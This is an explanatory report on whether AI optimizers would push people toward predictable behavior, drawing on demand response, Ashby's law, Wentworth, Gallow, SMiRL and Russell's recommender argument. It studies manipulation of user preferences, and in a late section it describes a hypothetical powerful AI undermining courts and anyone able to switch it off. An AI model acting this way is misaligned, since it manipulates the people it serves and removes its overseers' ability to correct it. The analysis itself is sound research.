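# Would a powerful AI make human behavior simpler and more predictable?

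## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many automated systems have targets that depend on what people do, such as how much electricity a city uses, whether a car crosses a junction safely or how long someone listens to a podcast. People's behavior is often the hardest part to predict. A system that can affect people might therefore do better if they had fewer options, were more alike or wanted different things. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether a powerful AI would push human life in that direction.

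Home thermostats are a small example. An electricity company that expects a shortage on a hot afternoon can turn down its customers' air conditioning remotely, usually paying them in return. Engineers call this demand response. *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves* (Gearino, 2026) describes an Illinois program that links home appliances for the same purpose. Suppose software runs such a program, and its score depends on cutting demand by a fixed amount between four and seven o'clock. The residents may well be its main source of error. Up to 30 percent of households in such programs override the new setting, according to figures cited in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2025), and a utility that misses its target can face large penalties.

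The overrides are hard to predict because people make them for many different reasons. Pathak and colleagues sent short phone surveys to residents of 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, asking what they had just changed in the house or in their activity, and why. Of 220 explanations, 118 were only about being too hot or too cold, but almost half involved something else at least in part, such as a spouse's wishes or a video call that someone wanted to hear. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), an analysis of 27,000 thermostats, notes that people may also turn up the heat in advance when they expect the company to turn it down.

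One remedy is a better model of the residents. *CityLearn v2* (2024) reports a simulation in which learning controllers adapted to two types of occupant with different override habits. Electricity use fell by about 17 percent during the events, and overrides became rarer over time. The other remedy is to take the override away. The Colorado utility Xcel did this to 22,000 customers for several hours on a hot Tuesday, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The customers had voluntarily accepted the program's terms for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and Xcel said it was the first such lockout in six years. A company made that decision, but software scored on the same target would also have a reason to block overrides, because a household that cannot override adds no override error.

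The same choice came up with self-driving cars. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that his message to pedestrians was "Please be lawful and please be considerate", since software recognizes people more reliably at crosswalks. Waymo and Uber said they meant to build cars for the world as it is. Ng's approach had a precedent. The historian Peter Norton told the newspaper that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because car makers lobbied for it in the 1920s.

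### Optimizers and instrumental goals

An optimizer is a system that picks actions because they raise the expected score of some objective. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, writes this as a choice among policies, where a policy π is a plan for what to do in each situation and U is the score:

π\* = argmax E[U | π]

The formula selects the available policy with the highest expected score. It has no term for how predictable people are. If that policy makes people predictable, their predictability is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Arbital compares this to air travel, where we can explain why everyone on a plane has a ticket without supposing that they love buying tickets.

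An instrumental goal is convergent if it would serve agents with very different final goals. Money and energy are the usual candidates. Being useful is not enough to make something a convergent goal. Arbital points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveler to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Locking thermostats may help a utility reach its target, but a large battery or a better forecast reaches it at lower cost. Anyone arguing that optimizers will simplify people therefore has to show that doing so works better than the alternatives.

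### Legibility and predictability

Legibility is how easily an outside party can identify, classify and count people and what they do. The term comes from James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied how states simplified the societies they governed. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) illustrates it with a road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names suit the people in both towns, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a unique name because several other towns also have a Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77.

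The road was always legible to the neighbors. MacIver argues more generally, in *Legibility as a relationship*, that legibility holds between a thing and a particular observer, and that power largely determines which of the two adapts to the other. In this report, the observer is an AI system and it observes people. AI researchers also use "legibility" for how easily human overseers can follow an AI's reasoning, which is a separate subject.

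Predictability is how well a person's next action can be forecast. It differs from legibility, since a state may hold someone's name, address and tax number and still be unable to predict what she will do tonight. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, define predictability as the highest accuracy any method could achieve, which a particular forecaster may fall short of. A utility's forecasts can therefore improve without the residents it serves becoming simpler, if its software gets closer to that limit while they behave as before. The residents have become simpler only if their behavior has changed in a way that raises the limit.

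### Three routes to a simpler population

A system could make people easier to predict by constraint, which means leaving them fewer options. The Xcel lockout is a clear example, because the residents wanted the same things as before but could no longer adjust their thermostats.

Homogenization means people become more alike. It can save effort for a system that deals with millions of people, because one model then fits them all. It can happen without force or intention.

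Manipulation changes what people want or believe through influence that bypasses their reasoning or that they would reject if they understood it. A false blackout warning, sent to keep residents away from their thermostats, would count. Definitions vary. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four elements in existing definitions: an incentive to influence the person, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. Covertness helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind, and from coercion, which is done openly.

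Preference shift is a broader term for any change a system causes in what a person wants. Many of these shifts are harmless or welcome, as when someone discovers jazz through a music app. Tastes also change with no system involved, so researchers who find changed preferences still have to work out what would have happened without the system.

### Measuring predictability with entropy

Researchers often measure predictability by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. De Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti (2026), in *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns*, give the case of a person who visits eight places equally often. Each question can rule out half of the places that remain, so three questions find her, and her entropy is 3 bits. If she spends most of her time at home, "Is she at home?" usually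 settles the matter at once and the entropy is lower. When the outcome is certain it is zero. The formula, with p(i) for the share of occasions on which outcome i occurs, is:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Suppose four people each spend every evening on one of four activities: reading, running, cooking or chess. Entropy can describe both each person's evenings and the population's mix, which is everyone's evenings pooled with the names removed.

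| Case | Entropy per person | Entropy of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Each chooses at random every evening | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| (b) Each always does a different activity | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| (c) All four always do the same activity | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The best possible guess about anyone's evening is right a quarter of the time in case (a) and always right in (b) and (c). Each activity takes up a quarter of the evenings in both (a) and (b), so a survey that counted only totals would show no change between them, even though all four people are perfectly predictable in (b).

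Forecasting in case (b) also depends on legibility, because an observer has to know which person is which. Without names, a guess has a one in four chance of being right. In case (c) names don't help, because everyone is reading. The difference between the two columns, 2 bits in (b) and zero in the other cases, is the amount of information a person's identity gives about their evening.

Personalization can move people from (a) toward (b) by learning what each person likes best and offering little else. Standardization can move them toward (c) by giving everyone the same list or rule. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports something like the move toward (b) in an experiment on 852,937 Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. Some users saw ten podcasts chosen for them based on the music they listened to. The rest saw the ten most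 popular podcasts among users of their own age group, gender and country. Personalized picks raised podcast streams by 28.90 percent. Among users who streamed podcasts, personalization lowered the entropy of each person's podcast categories by 11.51 percent and raised diversity across users by 5.96 percent. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy figure is weaker evidence than the rest, because personalization also changed which users started streaming podcasts.

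Other experiments have found the opposite. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or higher and lowered diversity overall. They explain how this can happen with an example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all of them to split their time equally between A and B. Entropy per person rises from 0 bits to 1, while entropy of the overall mix falls from 2 bits to 1, so the users become more alike but individually less predictable. Evidence that people are becoming more alike therefore doesn't show that individuals are becoming easier to predict, or vice versa.

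Entropy can also mislead. Someone who reads, runs, cooks and plays chess in strict rotation scores 2 bits by the formula, though anyone who notices the order can predict her perfectly. Short records miss rare events, which makes people look more regular than they are. De Sojo and colleagues examined a month of location data from 543,155 smartphone users and found that the number of places visited and the number of visits together explained 90.7 percent of the differences in entropy between people. An apparent gap in entropy of 5.16 percent between men and women shrank to 0.95 percent when they compared people with similar counts. Researchers who find a fall in entropy therefore need to check whether the amount of data also fell.

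### How a system might learn to change people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation, acts, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes the method as suited to making a series of decisions with limited feedback. Heating a house is a fair example. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that, in a 30-day trial in an occupied home, the learning controller improved on the baseline's energy performance by about 8 or 21 percent, depending on how the analysis corrected for temperature. The occupants filed three complaints of discomfort.

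The score is called the reward, and designers have to build it from things they can measure. A thermostat program might earn points for electricity saved and lose points for each override. This reward doesn't include comfort, so the program loses no points whether a resident is content, has given up, or has buttons that no longer work. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behavior when the behavior raises its reward in training. For example, a recommender may gain engagement by making its users more predictable. They add that a system may never learn a behavior it has an incentive for, because it had too little data or training to find it.

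Much depends on the time horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count. Suppose a video app can show a viewer either cooking clips, which she clicks 60 percent of the time, or clips from an angry political channel. She has a 40 percent chance of clicking the first political clip, but seeing it would raise her chance of clicking each later one to 90 percent. Cooking clips yield more expected clicks over one step (0.6 versus 0.4), but political clips yield more over ten (8.5 versus 6). The political clips also make her easier to predict, lowering the entropy of her next click from 0.97 bits to 0.47, although the reward counts only clicks. A myopic system, trained to score well on the present step alone, gets no credit for raising later clicks.

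Recommender systems are the most familiar setting for these ideas. They choose which posts, videos, songs or products a user sees, generally based on what that user and others have clicked, watched or bought. Some learn over long horizons, but many do not. The Spotify model predicted which podcasts a user would follow. Its picks stayed fixed for the whole two weeks, so it could not have been steering anyone step by step toward a more predictable state, but individual entropy was still lower.

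That result is a reason to separate three questions: whether a system would gain from more predictable people, whether it would learn to pursue that gain, and whether people have in fact become more predictable. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two, and the main views in the debate depend on different ones. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, has proposed that a simpler world would serve almost any goal, which would give very different optimizers a common reason to simplify people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that systems rewarded for human responses learn to change the humans who give them. A contrary view is that the better a system predicts people as they are, the less it needs to simplify them. Another is that people grow more alike without any system aiming at it, because so many of them rely on the same few tools.

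## The view that a simpler world serves almost any goal

In *Simplifying the environment*, Kaj Sotala (2016) proposed a new convergent instrumental goal, which is to make the world simpler so that it becomes more predictable in ways that suit the agent. He reasoned that a world with more interacting parts is harder to predict. Go, for example, is harder than chess because it has more possible moves and because a single stone can change the game drastically in ways that are hard to foresee. An agent in a simpler world needs less computation to plan well, whatever its goal. Sotala therefore suggested that simplifying the world may be a special case of two better-known instrumental goals, acquiring resources and improving one's own intelligence.

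He saw the same pattern in human life. People build houses, which keep the indoor "weather" much the same all year. Programmers write layers of software that hide the details underneath, and people buy insurance against sudden losses, sometimes knowing that it costs them money on average. His example from AI was AlphaGo, a Go program that supposedly gave up points to make the rest of a game easier to compute. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala replied that he had seen people say so but had no source he could formally cite. The commenter also argued that risk aversion could explain insurance, and Sotala agreed that this was a good point.

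The insurance objection matters because an optimizer picks actions by their expected score alone. A steadier score with the same average is no better, so predictability helps only if it raises the average. It can when the optimizer must act before it knows what people will do. Suppose software runs a canteen that has to cook before anyone orders. Each diner picks one of four dishes at random, and the software scores a point whenever it has cooked the dish she wants. It can't average more than a quarter of a point per diner. If everyone always orders soup, it can score a full point per diner by cooking soup.

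But the canteen could also reach a full point by cooking each dish in seconds after it's ordered, and then the diners wouldn't have to be predictable.

### Agents that arrange their surroundings

Sotala was building on AI research from the 1990s about planning in everyday life. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, asked what it would mean for an agent to impose order on its surroundings to improve its own learning. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, pointed out that researchers generally assumed agents would exploit the regularities they found in the world. An agent that stays in the same world for a long time can also create regularities and maintain them.

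Sotala quotes six kinds of stability from a 1995 paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass. The everyday examples below come from that paper, except the one about flour. The right-hand column adds what each kind might look like when applied to other people.

| Kind of stability | Everyday example | Possible version with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Glasses go back to the same place after every wash | A delivery firm has customers collect parcels from lockers |
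| Schedule | Dinner happens at the same time every day | A utility pays households to run washing machines at night |
| Resource availability | Someone who bakes often never lets the flour run out | A taxi firm pays drivers to stay on call |
| Satisfaction (meeting several goals together) | People check their mail on the way into their building | A supermarket opens a pharmacy next to the checkout |
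| Plan use | A traveler always flies to conferences as late as he can | A call center handles every complaint with the same five questions |
| Cues | A paper left on the desk gets read the next day | An app sends its reminder at eight every morning |

In most of the original examples, an agent tidies its own cupboards or keeps to its own habits. Other people are hardly involved, except when someone sets a regular meeting time, so the extension to people is less secure than it looks in a table. A glass stays on its shelf, but customers may refuse to walk to the lockers, and the firm then has to pay them, persuade them or stop delivering to their doors. Hammond's 1990 paper described trade-offs in making an agent's surroundings as stable as possible, and these are presumably larger when the surroundings include people who can object.

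### A limit on control

A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, explains why a controller might want less variety around it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described control as a kind of game. Something in the world varies (the disturbance, D), a regulator chooses a response (R), and the two together determine the outcome (E). His law of requisite variety sets a minimum for how much the outcome must vary. In terms of entropy, it is:

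H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Suppose a house uses a whole number of kilowatts from 1 to 8 in a given hour, all equally likely. These eight behaviors have an entropy of 3 bits. The house has a battery that can supply 1, 3, 5 or 7 kilowatts, so the software that runs it has four responses, or 2 bits. The grid supplies the rest, and the software is meant to keep that amount constant. The best it can do is choose the battery setting that equals the demand or falls just below it. The grid then supplies either 0 or 1 kilowatt with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. By Ashby's law, no other rule for choosing among the same four settings would remove that bit.

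An engineer could add four settings to the battery, which would give it eight responses (3 bits) and let it match every demand exactly. Or someone could limit the residents to 1, 3, 5 or 7 kilowatts, which would reduce their demand to 2 bits and let the old battery match it. Either remedy brings the minimum down to zero, and the law gives no reason to prefer one over the other because it doesn't take prices into account.

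The proof is short. H(R|D) stands for the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance, and H(R,D) for the entropy of the two together. We can count the joint entropy in either order:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R,D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Ashby assumed that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The battery fits this assumption, because at any one setting each level of demand leaves a different amount for the grid. It follows that H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R), and therefore:

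H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D). The last term can't be negative, so the law follows. It is zero only when the disturbance fully determines the response, so the minimum H(E) is higher for a controller that responds partly at random.

Ashby also covered cases where the assumption fails, by subtracting a further constant, K, for variety that the situation itself absorbs. If a difference of 1 kilowatt doesn't matter to the grid, for example, the last bit of uncertainty disappears even though the battery and the residents are unchanged. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns against a popular version of the law that leaves out this constant and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as its environment. A bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet it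 finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

In a later chapter, Ashby turned to regulators that are much smaller than the system they face, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump. He wrote that such a regulator may have to accept lower standards or become more capable. Its only other option is to discover a constraint, meaning that the disturbances vary less than they first seemed to. For example, the household's eight levels of demand might turn out to follow the days of the week. Hammond and Converse's point about regularities applies here too, because an agent with enough influence can create a constraint rather than discover one. Sotala's proposal needs that extra step, which doesn't follow from Ashby's law.

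A million such households acting independently have a combined entropy of 3 million bits. If software can only send the whole city one of four prices, its response carries at most 2 bits. If every household always did what the others did, the combined entropy would be 3 bits. This seems to give a controller a powerful reason to make people alike.

Entropy reflects how many possibilities there are but not how far apart they are, which can matter more. Suppose a city has a million households that each use 4.5 kilowatts on average, for a total of about 4.5 gigawatts. When the households act independently, their highs and lows mostly cancel out, and the total typically strays from its average by only about 0.05 percent. When they all rise and fall together, it typically strays by about 51 percent. An operator whose target depends on the total would therefore much prefer independent households.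 Similarity helps a controller that deals with people one at a time, like a canteen that cooks for each diner, but it can do serious harm to one that relies on differences averaging out.

Ashby also applied his law to politics, writing that Hitler's control over Germany, which he noted was commonly called total, was in the law's terms "just 1 man-power, and no more." A dictator can take in and respond to only so much, so he has reason to want subjects who need less attention. An AI that could attend to millions of people separately would have much more capacity to regulate, so it would have less need than a dictator to restrict people, though it would also be better able to do so.

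### Maximizing utility as making the world match a target

Ashby's law is about keeping an outcome steady. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth derived a result that covers any agent that maximizes expected utility. He was trying to make precise the idea that optimizing means pushing the world into a small set of states, and entropy appears directly in the result.

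Let P be the probability distribution of what actually happens, which the agent can influence, and let u(x) be the utility of outcome x. The first step is to turn the utilities into a second distribution, Q, which gives more probability to outcomes the agent prefers:

Q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

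−log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x)

The left side is the number of bits it takes to record outcome x in a code designed for Q, where probable outcomes have short codes. Since Z and α are fixed, the average number of bits falls exactly when average utility rises. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore also minimizing the average length of a description of the world, written in a code that suits its goals. This average splits into two parts:

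−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of what happens. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) and measures how far the actual distribution P is from the target Q. It is zero when the two are the same. On this reading, every maximizer of expected utility is trying both to make the world more predictable and to make it resemble a target.

An example can test whether the split proves Sotala's proposal, as it seems to. Suppose an electric car owner charges her car at night, in the morning, in the afternoon or in the evening, and a power company's software has a plan that works only if she charges at night. Night charging has a utility of 1, the other times have a utility of 0, and α is log₂ 3, about 1.58. The target distribution is then (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Recording a night charge takes 1 bit, and recording a charge at any other time takes 2.58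 bits.

| What the owner does | Entropy | Divergence from target | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a time at random | 2 bits | 0.19 bits | 2.19 bits |
| Follows the target distribution | 1.79 bits | 0 bits | 1.79 bits |
| Always charges at night | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always charges in the evening | 0 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |

Full compliance costs least, so the software gains if she becomes completely predictable by always charging at night. Predictability alone doesn't help it. An owner who always charges in the evening is just as easy to forecast, but the software scores worse with her than with someone who charges at random, because random charging falls at night a quarter of the time.

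A stricter limit is that Wentworth's result applies only to behavior that affects the goal. Suppose the owner listens to one of four podcasts while the car charges, and the choice makes no difference to the plan. All four have the same utility, so the target is uniform, with a probability of 1/4 each. If she picks at random, the entropy is 2 bits and the divergence is zero. If she always plays the same podcast, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 2 bits. The total is 2 bits either way, so the software can't lower it by making her choice more predictable.

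The pressure to simplify the world can be slight. A commenter on Wentworth's post, localdeity, imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a random quarter of its possible states and likes the rest equally. Optimizing that world perfectly only brings it down to 99.58 bits. Many human arrangements are like this. A road planner needs people not to drive on the wrong side or stop on the motorway, but almost anything else they do in their cars is fine. How much an optimizer would simplify human behavior depends on how much of that behavior would interfere with its plan.

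Wentworth also showed that we can always redraw the description so that the entropy part never changes. In his example, an agent decides whether a coin or a die will settle some variable. If the description records both the coin flip and the die roll in every case, its entropy is the same whichever the agent picks. The same approach works for the thermostat lockout in Colorado. When the company locks the thermostats, a description of their settings alone loses entropy, but one that also includes the settings residents would like, and would normally choose, keeps the same entropy because their wishes vary as much as before. The decomposition describes what an optimizer does to the variables we have chosen to list, and it gives us no reason to expect a separate drive toward order on top of the agent's goal.

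### Do random goals favor certainty?

We should expect an agent to pursue a convergent instrumental goal even if we know nothing about what the agent wants. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested several proposed goals this way in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In the version relevant here, each way the world could turn out gets a desirability score drawn independently from the same bell curve, and Sia picks the act with the highest expected score.

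Gallow proved that Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. This is because averages tend toward the middle. An act that leads to one world for certain gets that world's full score, which may be very high or very low. An act that could equally well lead to any of four worlds gets the average of four independent scores, which typically varies half as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to have either the highest or the lowest score, and Sia chooses the act with the highest.

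The effect is small. Suppose one act is certain to lead to one world, and two others could each lead to any of four equally likely worlds. Under Gallow's assumptions, the certain act is best about 40 percent of the time and the other two about 30 percent each. The certain act's share would not pass 50 percent however many worlds the other two could lead to. With only two acts there is no bias, and each is best half the time. Gallow's own three-act example gives chances of 38, 33 and 29 percent.

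In an earlier draft of the paper, Gallow compared this to asking someone for a number between one and one billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but 500,000,000 is still very unlikely. He also doubted that the bias would lead Sia to get rid of humanity. A future without people may not be more predictable than one with them. Even if it were, the plan for getting there could depend on people's reactions, which would be hard to foresee. Milder plans have the same problem. Rationing electricity may make next year's demand easier to forecast, but people might protest against the rationing in ways that are hard to predict.

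Gallow's result supports a weak form of Sotala's claim, since it shows a general bias toward certainty without assuming that Sia has any particular goals. But the bias isn't specifically about people. Sia could leave less to chance by avoiding decisions that involve people, or by learning more about them before she acts. The assumption of random desires is doubtful for any system that developers train for a task, as Gallow acknowledged. He also found biases toward keeping one's desires and toward having more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the first in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. The second could work against simplification when an agent's options depend on people's freedom.

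### Systems rewarded for a stable world

Some researchers have built agents that seek predictability directly. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded reinforcement learning agents for reaching familiar states. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has seen so far, and at each step its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the new state:

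r = log p(s)

The agent receives a higher reward for states to which the model assigns a higher probability. Maximizing this reward over many steps amounts to minimizing the entropy of the agent's experience.

Berseth and colleagues agree that such an agent may simply sit still in a stable world, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. They focused on unstable worlds, where disruption comes from outside. In their example, a robot in changeable weather builds a shelter, which exposes it to unfamiliar states for a while, but once it is inside, every day is much like the last. In the video game Tetris, where new blocks keep falling and the board fills up in ever-changing patterns, agents learned to play well when rewarded only for familiarity. They also learned to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff and to shoot enemies in the game Doom.

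Two of these tests resemble the worry about people, because the surprises came from other agents. In Doom, the agents shot their unpredictable opponents. In another game, the agent had to escape from enemies through doors whose positions changed every time. Going through the doors made its experience more surprising at first, but led to a room that the enemies couldn't enter. The method can therefore produce agents that go through a disruptive period to reach a calmer one. But the researchers made predictability the final goal in these tests, while Sotala's claim is about systems that come to seek predictability because it helps them achieve some other goal.

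A simulation of electricity prices comes closer to that. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, wanted to improve a controller that sets energy prices for the workers in an office building. They were preparing for an experiment with real workers and tested the controller on simulated ones first. Each step stands for one day. The controller receives the grid's prices and sets its own, and the workers shift their electricity use to pay as little as possible. The controller's basic reward depends on how much the building has to pay for its energy. Arnold and colleagues added a second reward for stability:

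r = r(energy) + α × r(SMiRL)

r(SMiRL) = −Σ ( log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² )

The sum runs over the hours of the day. For hour i, sᵢ is the electricity the workers use, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the use the controller has previously seen at that hour. The controller loses reward when use at some hour is far from its usual level and when it varies a lot from day to day, so it earns more when the workers do the same thing every day. Arnold and colleagues thought this would also suit the workers, who could settle into habits instead of trying to make sense of an unstable system.

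The best value they found for the weight α was 0.12. With that weight, the controller settled on a good pricing policy at around step 50,000. A controller with no stability reward took until around step 110,000. Both ended with the same energy reward. So in this simulation, rewarding the controller for people's predictability helped it learn its task about twice as fast, which is the kind of benefit Sotala had in mind.

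The benefit depended on the weight. A weight of 0.01 made no significant difference. At 0.25 and above, the controller settled on a worse policy than the ordinary one did. Arnold and colleagues suspect that too much emphasis on avoiding surprise kept it from exploring. A controller that makes its surroundings regular too early may never discover an arrangement that serves its goal better.

The policy that worked had another problem. It moved the workers' electricity use out of the peak price period but packed it into the time just before prices rose. One building can do this without much harm, but if many did, they would create a new peak, which is bad for the grid. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't account for this harm, and say it would be simple to change the reward so that demand spreads out. Still, the case is a small version of the million households that all move together,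 and it shows how a system can make people's behavior more regular in a way that raises its own score and burdens everyone else.

The ordinary controller is more relevant to Sotala's view because its reward depended only on energy costs. The workers' electricity use still became more regular as the controller trained, though later and less than with the stability reward. We would expect this if predictability were a useful by-product of pursuing some other goal. However, a controller that has found a good set of prices mostly stops experimenting, so the workers face similar prices every day and respond in similar ways. Part of the fall in entropy may therefore come from the controller's own behavior having settled down, and the simulation doesn't separate the two explanations.

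The simulated workers were also very simple. The researchers programmed them to shift their electricity use when prices were high, and the controller learned to rely on that. Real workers have deadlines and colleagues, and may lose interest in the prices after a week. The simulated workers could not resent the scheme or find a way around it, so we can learn little from the experiment about how hard it would be to make real people this predictable.

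### What the pressure would look like in a powerful system

Suppose a system had broad influence over a country's economy and the goal of maximizing industrial output over the next century. Much more of human life would affect its goal than if it were managing a battery or an office building. What people eat would affect how it used the land, and where they lived would affect its roads and power lines. A strike would stop its factories, and an election could end its influence. Even the choice of podcast, which made no difference to the car-charging plan, might matter a little, because podcasts can lead to strikes and elections. This is the best case for thinking that a powerful optimizer would simplify people in general, because Wentworth's result exempts whatever is irrelevant to the goal, and less is irrelevant to a goal this broad.

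The first changes might not seem oppressive, and many people might welcome them. The system could start with cheap standard housing close to work, a few reliable models of car and default schedules that most people never bother to change, all of which would reduce the number of situations it had to plan for. It would have little reason to interfere with hobbies such as chess, but more reason to interfere with independent courts, rival inventors and anyone able to switch it off, because a single surprising act by any of them could do great damage. People could therefore keep a great deal of harmless variety while losing most of their ability to change how society is run.

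Several steps in this argument are conjecture. It assumes that the system has a wide, long-term goal and that simplifying people would take fewer resources than the alternatives. A powerful system could reduce its need for predictable people by building large reserves, responding to each person separately or designing factories that still run when workers stay home. Ashby's law allows for these options but doesn't rank them. Ranking them would require estimates of the resources each would take at that scale, which nobody has made so far.

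The direct evidence on whether the system would discover the strategy comes from games and simulated office workers, and in most of these studies the researchers made predictability part of the reward. None of the studies involved a general system that chose to simplify real people's behavior because doing so helped with some other goal.

Sotala was himself unsure how an AI trying to take over the world would simplify it. He pointed out that the AI could draw on people's detailed research on the existing world. If it destroyed institutions or ways of life, it would create a situation that nobody had studied, which might be harder to predict. He also acknowledged that an AI facing human adversaries might want to complicate the world for them. He noted that when people simplify their own surroundings, they usually add structure, such as houses and insurance contracts. An AI that did the same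 might keep most existing institutions and add standards, schedules and contracts that made their behavior easier to predict.

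## The view that systems rewarded for human responses learn to change people

Sotala was thinking of agents powerful enough to rearrange the world around them, but Stuart Russell has made a related claim about much simpler software that billions of people already use. *Human Compatible* (2019) discusses the algorithms that select posts for social media feeds. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximize the probability that a user clicks. Russell argued that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to look for posts the user already likes, because once her preferences are predictable, it can supply posts that she is likely to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so pushing users toward extremes would help the algorithm get more clicks.

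Russell described the mechanism in more detail on a World Economic Forum podcast. The algorithm represents each person only as a history of what it showed her and whether she clicked, perhaps for the last 100 or 1,000 posts. Training adjusts how it responds to these histories so that clicks increase over the long term. If a series of posts tends to change people so that they click more, training will favor that series. A single post has little effect, but someone may respond to hundreds a day. Russell didn't think the companies had intended this, and he pointed out that the algorithm has no concept of human beings.

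Russell's confidence in the claim has varied. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote that these algorithms will learn to manipulate people, citing an opinion article he had written for *Wired* with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from Russell's research center, the three partly blamed such algorithms for a rise in political radicalism and proposed that a body like the US drug regulator require trials before companies release them. In the interview, Russell was more cautious, calling the real-world evidence suggestive but "not conclusive" because social media companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves. He based his claim on mathematical models of how the algorithms learn.

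### Predictable users and profitable users

A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but generates no clicks, so predictability can't be exactly what a click-maximizing algorithm gains from. The table shows how clicks can increase without the user becoming more predictable, assuming she has the same chance of clicking on every post.

| Chance of a click | Expected clicks per 100 posts | Entropy of each response |
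|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 100 | 0 bits |

An algorithm that raised a user's chance of clicking from 0.1 to 0.5 would get five times as many clicks from her, while making her as unpredictable as a coin toss. Raising it to 0.9 would make her more predictable again, but only because she would be clicking on nearly everything.

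Predictability matters more when the algorithm has to choose between topics, because it can get more clicks from a user with a strong taste once it learns what that taste is. Suppose one user clicks on cooking, sport and politics posts 40 percent of the time each, while another clicks on politics 90 percent of the time, cooking 20 percent and sport 10 percent. An algorithm that picks topics at random gets an average of 0.4 clicks per post from either user. An algorithm that knows their tastes still gets 0.4 from the first user, but it can get 0.9 from the second by showing her only politics.

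A better statement of Russell's claim is that the algorithm gains from users who are easy to satisfy. Later in the essay, he lists among the unsolved problems how to prevent AI systems from having a reason to make human preferences "easier to satisfy". *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, gives two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy. More content may exist for them, or they may be strong preferences, which produce more engagement than neutral ones.

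The two reasons have different consequences for people. If users with strong preferences produce more reward, narrowing people's interests increases the algorithm's reward. If reward depends on how much content exists for an interest, the algorithm gains only by moving people from rare interests to common ones, such as from silent films to football. This would make them more alike, but not necessarily more predictable as individuals. The easiest user to satisfy would be someone who enjoyed everything, so an algorithm that could give people a taste for all topics would gain nothing by narrowing their interests.

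### A causal test for incentives

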